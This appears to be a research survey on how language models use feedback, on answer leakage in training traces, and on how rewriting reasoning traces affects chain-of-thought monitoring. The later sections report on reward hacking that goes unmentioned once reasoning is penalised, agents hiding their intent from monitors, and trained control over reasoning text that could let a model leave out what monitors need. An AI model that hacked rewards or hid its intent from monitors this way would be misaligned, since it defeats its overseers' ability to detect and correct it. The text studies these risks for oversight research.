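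Each time a model is asked to try again, it learns that its last answer was wrong. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing about the subject but never repeats a guess has a 25% chance of success on its first guess, 50% by its second, 75% by its third and 100% by its fourth. The first rejection narrows four options to three, which gives the model log₂(4/3), or about 0.42, bits of information. The second gives about 0.58 bits and the third 1 bit. The total is 2 bits, the amount needed to identify one option in four, so three rejections reveal the answer as completely as stating it would.

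Rejection reveals far less when there are many possible answers. Ruling out one of the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem gives about 0.0014 bits of information. Extra attempts still help, because each is another chance to succeed. The final accuracy is a fair measure of what the model can do if its answers will also be checked when it is deployed, as tests check a program, but it isn't evidence that the model can find its own mistakes.

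### Feedback from a model that knows the solution

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models improve when given nearly ideal feedback. A solver attempts a problem and, if its answer is wrong, receives feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Its prompt includes all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The loop ends at the first correct answer, so accuracy cannot fall from one round to the next.

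They compared three kinds of feedback: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, a critique by the solver itself, and a critique by GPT-4.1 mini. Both critics had the correct answer, and for AIME 2024, MATH-500, the GPQA science questions and two multiplication tasks, they also had a full solution. They were told to explain which step was wrong and how to reach the correct answer, without revealing that answer.

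A program searched each message for the complete answer and replaced it with "[masked]", in case a critic revealed it anyway. The program did not mask intermediate steps, so in the shop problem it would hide the 6 but not the 30 dollars spent on notebooks.

Even with this help, the best models ended 15% to 25% below their target on AIME (roughly five to seven problems) and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. The target is the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. Leakage should have made these gaps smaller, so it doesn't weaken the finding that models often fail to use good feedback. Another model classified the remaining errors for two versions of Claude 3.7 and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset, to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Jiang and colleagues found no sign that overconfidence or familiarity with the topic was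 the cause, and different models got stuck on different questions.

The improvements are harder to interpret than the shortfalls. Llama-4-Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques and 85.9% when told only that its answer was wrong. GPQA questions normally have four options, so a model that eliminated them one by one would have scored 100%. On two other multiple-choice tests, however, Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options after repeated rejection, which suggests that few of them eliminate options systematically.

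In one attempted remedy, a program samples 25 answers, discards any that have already failed, and picks one at random from the rest. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, though not to the target. On multiple-choice questions, the higher score is poor evidence that the solver had become better at using feedback, because the program removed the rejected answers for it.

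### Teachers with and without the answer

Measuring how much of an improvement comes from feedback requires a comparison in which the solver tries again without it. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison. The study used 13 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, each both as a solver and as a teacher that writes feedback. Solvers had up to ten attempts. In the comparison runs, the solver received only a request to revise its previous solution. Those runs also stopped at the first right answer, so their results include any effect of the stopping rule.

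| Task | Retrying only | Solver's own feedback | Best teacher | Share of the best teacher's gain that retrying alone achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% | 56% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% | 51% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% | 50% |

About half of the improvement needed no feedback. The true share may be higher, because Cupiał and colleagues chose the best teacher for each solver after seeing the results, which favours lucky pairings. A solver's own feedback could even be worse than none. GPT-OSS-120B reached 67.8% on Omni-MATH by retrying without feedback, but only 61.5% with its own feedback. Differences between solvers mattered much more than differences between teachers, accounting for over three-quarters of the variation in improvement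 on every task. This fits the finding that models struggle to use good feedback.

The teachers in this table had no answers or solutions, but they saw test results for Codeforces and, for ARC-AGI-1, a report on how the attempt differed from the hidden correct grid. A further experiment with four Gemma 4 models varied what the teacher knew. The figures are averages of the accuracy reached by the first attempt, by the second, and so on up to the tenth.

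| Task | No answer | Answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 42.8% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Codeforces | 54.7% | Not tested | 55.6% |
| Linguini | 15.1% | 33.1% | Not tested |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30.3% | 32.8% | Not tested |

On Omni-MATH, the full solution helped no more than the answer alone. The large effect was on Linguini, where accuracy after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. A teacher given the answer may diagnose mistakes better, or it may reveal the answer in its feedback.

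Cupiał and colleagues checked for the second possibility on Omni-MATH and Linguini, using Gemma 4 26B as the solver throughout and varying the teacher. A language-model judge read the solution, the solver's attempt and the teacher's reply, and flagged replies that leaked confidential information in a way that trivially helped the solver. The judge flagged at most 5% of any teacher's replies. Teachers without the answer leaked least, and what a teacher had access to affected leakage most among the smaller teachers.

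A 5% chance of a leak in each reply adds up over repeated attempts. A solver that fails nine times receives nine replies, and if leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Most teachers leaked less than 5% of the time, and leaks probably cluster on the same problems, but leakage could still explain a noticeable part of a 27-point rise. A more informative audit would count how many of the problems solved after feedback had a leak in the final message.

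The judge's instructions also allow replies that give away the method. In one sample dialogue, a grid puzzle requires copies of a shape arranged in a cross. GPT-OSS-120B, as the teacher, states the correct rotation for each arm of the cross, so the solver only has to draw the result. The teacher could do the same in real use if it inferred the rotations from the puzzle's examples, but not if it worked them out from a report on the hidden grid. A judge can't tell which happened by reading the reply, because the text is the same in both cases.

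### Penalising answers that become suddenly predictable

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ReQueR, a system that rewrites the question instead of the reasoning trace. A 4-billion-parameter refiner writes a clearer version of each question, which a separate solver then answers. The refiner is trained by reinforcement learning and earns a reward when the solver is right. It never receives the answer, but it can solve the problem itself and put the result in the question. This earns the reward in training without making the question any clearer, and in use it would mislead the solver whenever the refiner is wrong. ReQueR uses a penalty that can catch a leaked 7 even when it is written as "seven" or "2³ − 1", which a mask that looks for the number would miss.

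The penalty depends on the perplexity of the correct answer *a*, as measured by a judge model:

PPL(*a* | *q*) = exp[−(1/*L*) log P(*a* | *q*)],

where *L* is the number of tokens in the answer. If *q*′ is the rewritten question, the refiner loses one point when

PPL(*a* | *q*) / [PPL(*a* | *q*′) + ε] > 5,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A right answer from the solver earns one point. A leak that produces a right answer therefore earns 0, the same as an honest rewrite that fails, and a leak that still produces a wrong answer earns −1.

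Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many real roots *p*(*p*(*x*)) = 0 has, where *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − 3*x* + 1. The answer is 7. The last row of the table is for a different question.

| Rewrite | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds that the answer equals 2³ − 1 | 35.81 | 2.05 | 17.5 | Yes |
| Adds that the answer is seven | 35.81 | 1.10 | 32.6 | Yes |
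| Changes "What is 1 + 1?" to "Compute the sum of 1 and 1" | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.17 | No |

The ratio does not flag the last rewrite because the answer was already predictable. In a test with deliberately inserted leaks, the threshold of 5 caught about 87% of them.

That threshold can miss leaks on multiple-choice questions. If a judge model assigns equal probability to four options, the perplexity of the right one is 4. A complete leak lowers it to 1, which gives a ratio of only 4 and no penalty. This may not have mattered for Zhou and colleagues, who used mathematics problems for this stage of training, but multiple-choice questions would need a lower threshold. The threshold could also penalize a rewrite that reduces a problem to one line of arithmetic without giving away the answer.

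Removing the penalty lowered accuracy for all three solvers on both benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly early in training and then declined, as one would expect if the refiner had learned to insert answers.

The same ratio could screen feedback by comparing the answer's perplexity before and after the solver reads the message. As with leakage measures for training data, the threshold should come from a batch of text written without knowledge of the answer, in this case teachers' messages.

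### How often revision rescues or spoils an answer

The rescue rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects, and the harm rate *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a model starts with accuracy *A* and revises everything, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *A*)*r* − *Ah*.

A model that is right 90% of the time gains only if its rescue rate is more than nine times its harm rate.

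Studies that stop at the first right answer never revise a right answer, so they can measure only the rescue rate, which is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. One can calculate from the results of Cupiał and colleagues that, within nine revisions, retrying alone rescued 27% of these answers on Omni-MATH, while the best teachers rescued 48%. On Linguini, the figures were 8% and 18%.

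Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, measured both kinds of change, but for parts of an answer, using ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine every cell of a grid. The usual method, multi-turn feedback, sends corrections as new messages. After each such message, over 90% of the cells that had been right stayed right. But if each of 12 right cells independently had a 95% chance of staying right, all 12 would do so only 54% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, which would make it less likely that any of the 12 became wrong.

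The feedback in this experiment gives the correct answer for up to four cells at a time, for example that the name of House 1 is Eric and not Alice. The solver can correct those cells by copying, but to correct other wrong cells it has to work out what the feedback implies. Choi and colleagues count the two kinds of correction separately, because a combined score would credit the solver with reasoning when it had only copied the answer. Under multi-turn feedback, both correction rates declined over successive rounds, and the rate for cells that the feedback did not name eventually fell below 10%.

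In their alternative, in-place feedback, the user edits the solver's previous response, correcting the faulty passage and deleting whatever depends on it. The solver then continues from there. This applies the cut-and-resume method, described earlier for making training traces, while the model is in use. In the automated tests, GPT-5-mini took the user's place. For mathematics and science, it was given the correct answer and wrote a critique. A further step removed any statement of that answer from the critique, and GPT-5-mini then made the edit.

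| Form of feedback | MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-hard, Gemma-3-4B | GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 55.0% | 49.2% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Critique as a new message | 86.2% | 82.8% | 46.0% | 27.0% |
| Edited response as a new message | 85.8% | 84.6% | 61.1% | 51.6% |
| In-place edit | 92.8% | 87.6% | 69.1% | 53.2% |

The scores are cumulative, so a problem stays solved once the solver has got it right. This version of GPQA has no answer options, so the solver can't work by elimination. For Gemma on GPQA, receiving the edited text was enough to produce nearly all of the advantage over ordinary critiques, whether or not the solver continued directly from that text. GPT-5-mini could see the answer when it wrote the correction, so some of this advantage may come from GPT-5-mini's own problem-solving. On MATH-hard, continuing directly from the edit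 mattered more.

In-place feedback also beat multi-turn feedback when the message only ruled out an answer, for example by stating that the name of House 1 was not Alice. This is better evidence for the method because the message contained no correction for the solver to copy. When a human expert edits a draft, the edit is meant to supply the right content, so leakage is a problem only if someone then counts the result as the model's own reasoning.

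Repair can also work without the correct answer. In *CoT²-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model scores each step of a trace using only the question and the trace. If a promising trace contains a weak step, the program keeps the text before that step and regenerates the rest. It stops when a trace's overall score is high enough, so the stopping rule doesn't use the correct answer either.

With Claude 4.5 and the same limit on model calls, repairing only selected traces gave 92.8% on the MATH benchmark, while repairing all of them gave 88.5% and used about 70% more tokens. On GPQA, the figures were 90.4% and 85.3%. Unnecessary repairs may have spoiled correct traces, or they may have used up calls that could have generated new traces. The overall scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but counting correct answers before and after repair would. The absolute figures should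 be read with caution, because another test in the same paper gives 77.1% on 500 MATH problems with the same limit.

Ma and colleagues also classified 115 failures, and in 16 of them the system had generated a correct answer but scored a wrong one higher. A program that checked each answer against the correct label and stopped at the first match would have solved all 16.

### Where the answer appears in a borrowed trace

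When one model receives another's partial trace, it may build on the reasoning or just copy the answer. Cheng and colleagues gave traces from three stronger models to four weaker ones. On AIME, the weaker models scored between 15.6% and 45.6% on their own, and the stronger ones between 70.0% and 84.4%. With complete traces, the weaker models came within an average of 0.2 points of the stronger ones. The weakest has only 0.6 billion parameters, so reading a trace is unlikely to have made it that good at competition mathematics.

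The leakage point is the first of the ten cuts where the text so far contains the correct answer. For AIME, a program searches for the answer as a separate number. For multiple-choice questions and logic grids, a language model helps find it.

One AIME example illustrates the earlier figures for that benchmark. The answer appeared 70% of the way through the trace. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, they succeeded only from that cut onwards, often all at the same point. When they could continue reasoning, several succeeded earlier and at different cuts.

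A single leakage point works less well for answers with many parts. On ZebraLogic, when the weaker models were forced to answer, 40.1% of first successes came before the complete solution had appeared in the trace. This is weak evidence that the models were reasoning, because the trace had stated 82.8% of the solution's parts on average by the first success. When the models could continue reasoning, the trace had stated only 37.7% of the parts by that point, so they worked out much more of the solution themselves.

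The same comparison could test feedback for leaks. If a solver that has to answer immediately is wrong before reading a message and right after reading it, the message probably contained most of the answer. If the solver succeeds only after further reasoning, the message is more likely to have been a real hint.

Cheng and colleagues also use the weaker models to decide, without the correct label, when to stop the stronger model. If several weaker models give the same answer from the same partial trace, the program stops the stronger model and uses that answer. Agreement is more reliable when it lasts across several points where the trace is cut. With forced answers on AIME, however, stable agreement often means only that the trace has already stated an answer. If that answer is wrong, the weaker models may all copy it.

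## Rewriting reasoning to change behaviour, and what it does to oversight

Developers also read reasoning traces to check what a model is doing, often using a second model as a monitor. Before a coding agent edits a failing test instead of fixing the bug, it may write down that plan. Training on rewritten traces could weaken this check. A rewriter usually replaces the reasoning but keeps an answer that came from somewhere else, so the student is trained to write reasoning that didn't produce the answer.

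A trace is faithful if it reflects the factors that shaped the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a test. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical oversight needs only monitorability. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a trace can give a monitor useful evidence without faithfully explaining how the model reached its answer.

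OpenAI relies heavily on this kind of monitoring, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, which quotes him, reports that the company's Astra model can do more than its predecessor without written reasoning and has more control over what it writes.

### The answer-first habit in students' own traces

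Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that students pick up habits from answer-conditioned traces. They measured how often each model stated its final answer, right or wrong, in the first fifth of its reasoning on MATH-500. None of the models could see the correct answer.

| Model | All usable responses | 387 problems that all three solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 38.7% | 37.1% |
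| Student trained on blind traces | 36.5% | 35.8% |
| Student trained on answer-conditioned traces | 48.7% | 45.2% |

The students differ by 12.2 points overall and by 9.4 points on the problems all three models solved, so differences in correctness explain only a small part of the gap. The overall gap was at least 11 points in each of three training runs.

Trace length explains more of the gap. The leaked student writes longer traces, and the gap on problems of matched difficulty shrinks to a few points when the window has a fixed length. The leaked student's median first mention came 23.8% of the way through the trace, compared with 28.7% for the blind student. Multiplying these percentages by the average trace lengths gives very roughly 4,300 and 4,000 characters, so the leaked student's typical first mention may not come earlier in absolute terms.

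Lee and colleagues say the student picks up a post-hoc habit, in which it settles on an answer and then justifies it. The position of the answer in the trace can't establish that. A model that states an answer early and then checks it may be accurately reporting what it did, and one that states its answer last may have settled on it at the start. A better test would be to cut or corrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Other researchers have done this with ordinary traces, but Lee and colleagues report no such test on these students. Their result shows that the student writes differently, but not whether its traces became less faithful.

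### Training with a specification the student never sees

Developers also rewrite or generate traces to change a model's behaviour. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the hidden information is a safety specification, written rules about which requests to refuse and how to respond to the rest. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version in which a stronger model writes the traces.

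1. Each training prompt has a label for its safety category.
2. The writer receives the prompt and the rules for that category, and produces a trace and a response.
3. A reward model filters the results.
4. The student learns to produce the trace and the response from the prompt alone.

The same paper finds that larger models write safer training data, and attributes some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the student's base model. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), these methods aim to make a model behave as if its prompt contained a safety warning when it doesn't. The survey also cites a finding that simple reasoning can give comparable safety. If so, a long discussion of the rules in a student's trace may not be what makes its response safe.

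This mismatch has the same form as answer leakage. If *s* is the specification, the writer samples from P(*c* | *q*, *s*) and the student has to write from *q* alone. But the specification is the same for thousands of prompts, while the answer changes with every question. For example, a rule might allow a model to explain how a medicine works but not to set a dose for a particular person. After enough examples, a student can store that rule in its weights and apply it to a medicine that wasn't in its training data. Learning that one customer bought 6 notebooks doesn't help it answer a question about the next customer. Robert and Qader's test also separates the two cases, because the student can come to know the rule but has to guess the answer.

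The category label is a less clear case because it describes one prompt. If an innocent-looking request has the label "fraud", the writer may treat it as fraud without any evidence in the text, and the student could learn to be suspicious for no reason. The student may also fail to learn a rule that rarely comes up in training.

The student learns to cite rules as well as follow them, which complicates oversight. A filter can check whether a response complies with the specification, but not whether the rule cited in the trace led to the response.

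### Rewriting traces to keep secrets

Reasoning models often repeat private information in their traces even when told not to, and an attacker can sometimes trick a model into copying its hidden reasoning into the reply. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a failure to follow instructions while reasoning.

In one study, gpt-oss-120b rewrote each of DeepSeek-R1's traces for GSM8K word problems to obey a randomly chosen instruction. The instruction set a format (such as a bullet-point plan), a style (such as the voice of Albert Einstein) or a type of reasoning (such as elimination). The student trained on the question, the instruction, the rewritten trace and the original answer. The instruction stays in the prompt during both training and use, unlike a hidden specification.

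The students that followed instructions best while reasoning followed them badly in their final answers. So Puerto and colleagues trained two small sets of add-on weights, one for reasoning and one for the final answer, and switched between them when the reasoning ended. They tested privacy on PasswordEval, where the model may reveal certain information only to users who give the right password, and must never write the password itself.

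| Model | Privacy score before | Privacy score after | Correct mathematics answers before | Correct mathematics answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.1 | 22.6 | 28.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.2 | 54.1 | 40.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1 | 85.1 | 41.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.2 | 93.1 | 45.0% | 28.0% |
| Phi-4, 3.8 billion parameters | 27.1 | 51.7 | 34.9% | 19.6% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 74.4 | 90.4 | 40.7% | 25.8% |

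Privacy improved for every model except the smallest, by up to 51.9 points, although the training examples for reasoning contained nothing about privacy. But all six models lost between 13 and 19 points in maths. Puerto and colleagues attribute the loss partly to a general trade-off between reasoning and following instructions and partly to overfitting on a small dataset. Training a student on the original DeepSeek-R1 traces would show how much of the loss comes from the rewriting.

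Improving privacy this way may also weaken oversight. To check a password without writing it, the model has to make the comparison outside its written reasoning, where a monitor can't follow it. This is acceptable if the aim is to protect the password, but the same skill would let a model leave out things a monitor needs to see. Puerto and colleagues chose supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement learning partly out of concern for monitorability, but their benchmarks don't measure it.

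### Correcting only the first violation

A much smaller edit can also teach a model to follow instructions about its reasoning. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B writes a trace, and an editor, a mixture of simple programs and GPT-5, finds the first place where the trace breaks an instruction. The editor replaces as little text as possible, and Qwen3-32B continues from there. This repeats until the trace complies.

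Suppose a model is told to reason in Chinese and answer in English. It begins reasoning in English, so the editor inserts a few Chinese words, and does so again whenever the model slips back into English. Once the model has switched to Chinese, it may also answer in Chinese, in which case a final edit switches it back to English.

Here the student is trained only on the replaced words, on average fewer than two tokens per edit, whereas SPLICE trained its student on the whole edited trace. A separate penalty keeps the rest of the student's predictions close to the original model's. The researchers either collected the edits once, before training, or kept collecting new ones from the student as it improved. The table also includes a student trained on complete GPT-5 responses and one trained by GRPO with a reward for compliance.

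| Training | Instructions of the kinds used in training | New kinds of instruction | Olympiad problems, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Whole edited traces | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Complete GPT-5 responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits only, collected once | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits only, collected throughout | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The second and fifth rows use the same edited traces. Limiting the loss to the edits more than doubled compliance. This advantage remained when Yakovleva and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the student close to the original model, though results varied more between runs. Training on GPT-5's responses worked well for compliance but lowered the mathematics score by 18 points, which Yakovleva and colleagues attribute to differences in how the two models reason.

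Another of their experiments is more worrying, because someone reading the traces could easily overestimate how much the model checks its work. They taught the model to draft a response, review it against the user's requirements and revise it if necessary. The editor corrected faulty reviews and added missing ones. The trained model followed the procedure in 92% of its responses, whereas the original never completed it. But of 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, the trained model flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it fixed about one faulty draft in nine. Accuracy on single requirements of the kinds used in training still rose from 85% to 96%.

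Both methods also increase a model's control over its own reasoning text, which is one of the abilities that make Astra hard to monitor. In the privacy study, training a model to follow harmless instructions about format and style also helped it leave out secrets. Such training might also help a model follow an instruction to hide a motive. MonitorBench, a set of monitorability tests, includes prompts that tell a model to omit whatever influenced its decision. Running those prompts before and after this kind of training would test this directly.

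### A penalty on written reasoning

Penalising a model for what it writes is riskier. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives figures for a small run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

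Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

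Suppose a sample contained 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, a sample of the same size at the end would contain 126, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found something similar. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward made agents behave better when training pressure was light, but with too much pressure they kept hacking and hid their intent. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that the evidence on reinforcement learning in general is less consistent, because monitorability fell in only some earlier studies.

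Fine-tuning on rewritten traces doesn't reward the student for evading whoever reads its reasoning, as a penalty can. Under a penalty, the student tries many texts and training reinforces the ones that score best, so a hack that the grader misses earns its full reward. Fine-tuning on a rewritten trace instead raises the probability of one fixed text.

A rewriter can still produce a silent hack directly, by deleting the sentence that admits to a shortcut while leaving the shortcut in the solution. SkillFactory's rule against mentioning the hint comes close to this, because in the traces that pass, the hint influenced the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it.

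### Direct tests of monitorability

Two studies train models on rewritten or specially guided traces and then measure how easy the models are to monitor. Both find improvements, but in both the researchers designed the traces to disclose more.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) give a model a two-option question with an added cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. They also run the model without the cue to see whether its answer changes. A second model then reads the trace written with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to produce a trace that leads to a correct prediction. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the rewrite and less likely to produce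 the original.

Monitoring improved by 35 points on a score that combines the share of influenced answers the monitor catches with the share of uninfluenced ones it clears. Rewriting was also five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone and generalised better. Training changes only whether the model admits to deferring to the professor, so it may still defer. The gain didn't extend to cues that argue against an answer, so the model seems to have learned something narrower than a general habit of disclosing what influenced it. The improvement was only 2 points on more varied questions about how the model would behave.

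Fu and colleagues cover more situations, including requests to fail a test on purpose and incentives to lie. In one method, they gave a frozen copy of the student extra guidance to describe in its traces how it used or rejected the added material. They withheld the reference answers from the copy to keep those answers out of the training data. Another model screened the traces and made small repairs without changing the answer. The student then trained on these traces without the guidance. Their other two methods were reinforcement learning and on-policy self-distillation.

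They also show why such gains are hard to measure. Let *p*₁ be how often the model gives the cued answer with the cue present, and *p*₀ how often it does so without the cue. At least a fraction *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ of the cued answers must then be due to the cue. If the monitor flags a share *d* of all cued answers, the share it catches of those the cue caused lies between

(*d* + *R* − 1)/*R* and *d*/*R*,

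with values outside the range from 0 to 1 set to those limits. Suppose the model gives the cued answer 80% of the time with the cue and 40% without it, and the monitor flags 60% of these answers. Then *R* is 0.5, and the monitor catches somewhere between 20% and 100% of the answers that the cue caused. An earlier measure of monitorability reports only the upper limit.

All three methods generally improved scores based on either limit across the twelve MonitorBench tasks, but the two limits sometimes gave different results. After on-policy self-distillation, Qwen3.5-4B's score on logic problems with answer cues rose by 12.45 points based on the upper limit but fell by 6.22 based on the lower one. Fu and colleagues accept that higher scores alone don't prove that a monitor catches more of the answers a cue caused.

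Training for shorter reasoning provides indirect evidence, since traces written with access to the answer also tend to be short. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested three such methods on three models. Monitorability stayed largely intact unless the traces became far shorter than the original model's. Faithfulness mostly declined, but this was because the models answered less consistently, not because the traces got worse.

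No published study seems to have trained matched student models, some on traces written with access to the answer and others on traces written without it, and then compared how faithful or monitorable the students' reasoning is. The gains that Hase and Potts, and Fu and colleagues, report are no substitute for that comparison, because their pipelines select traces that reveal what influenced the model. A pipeline built to raise accuracy instead selects traces that end in the right answer, and often removes any mention of where that answer came from.
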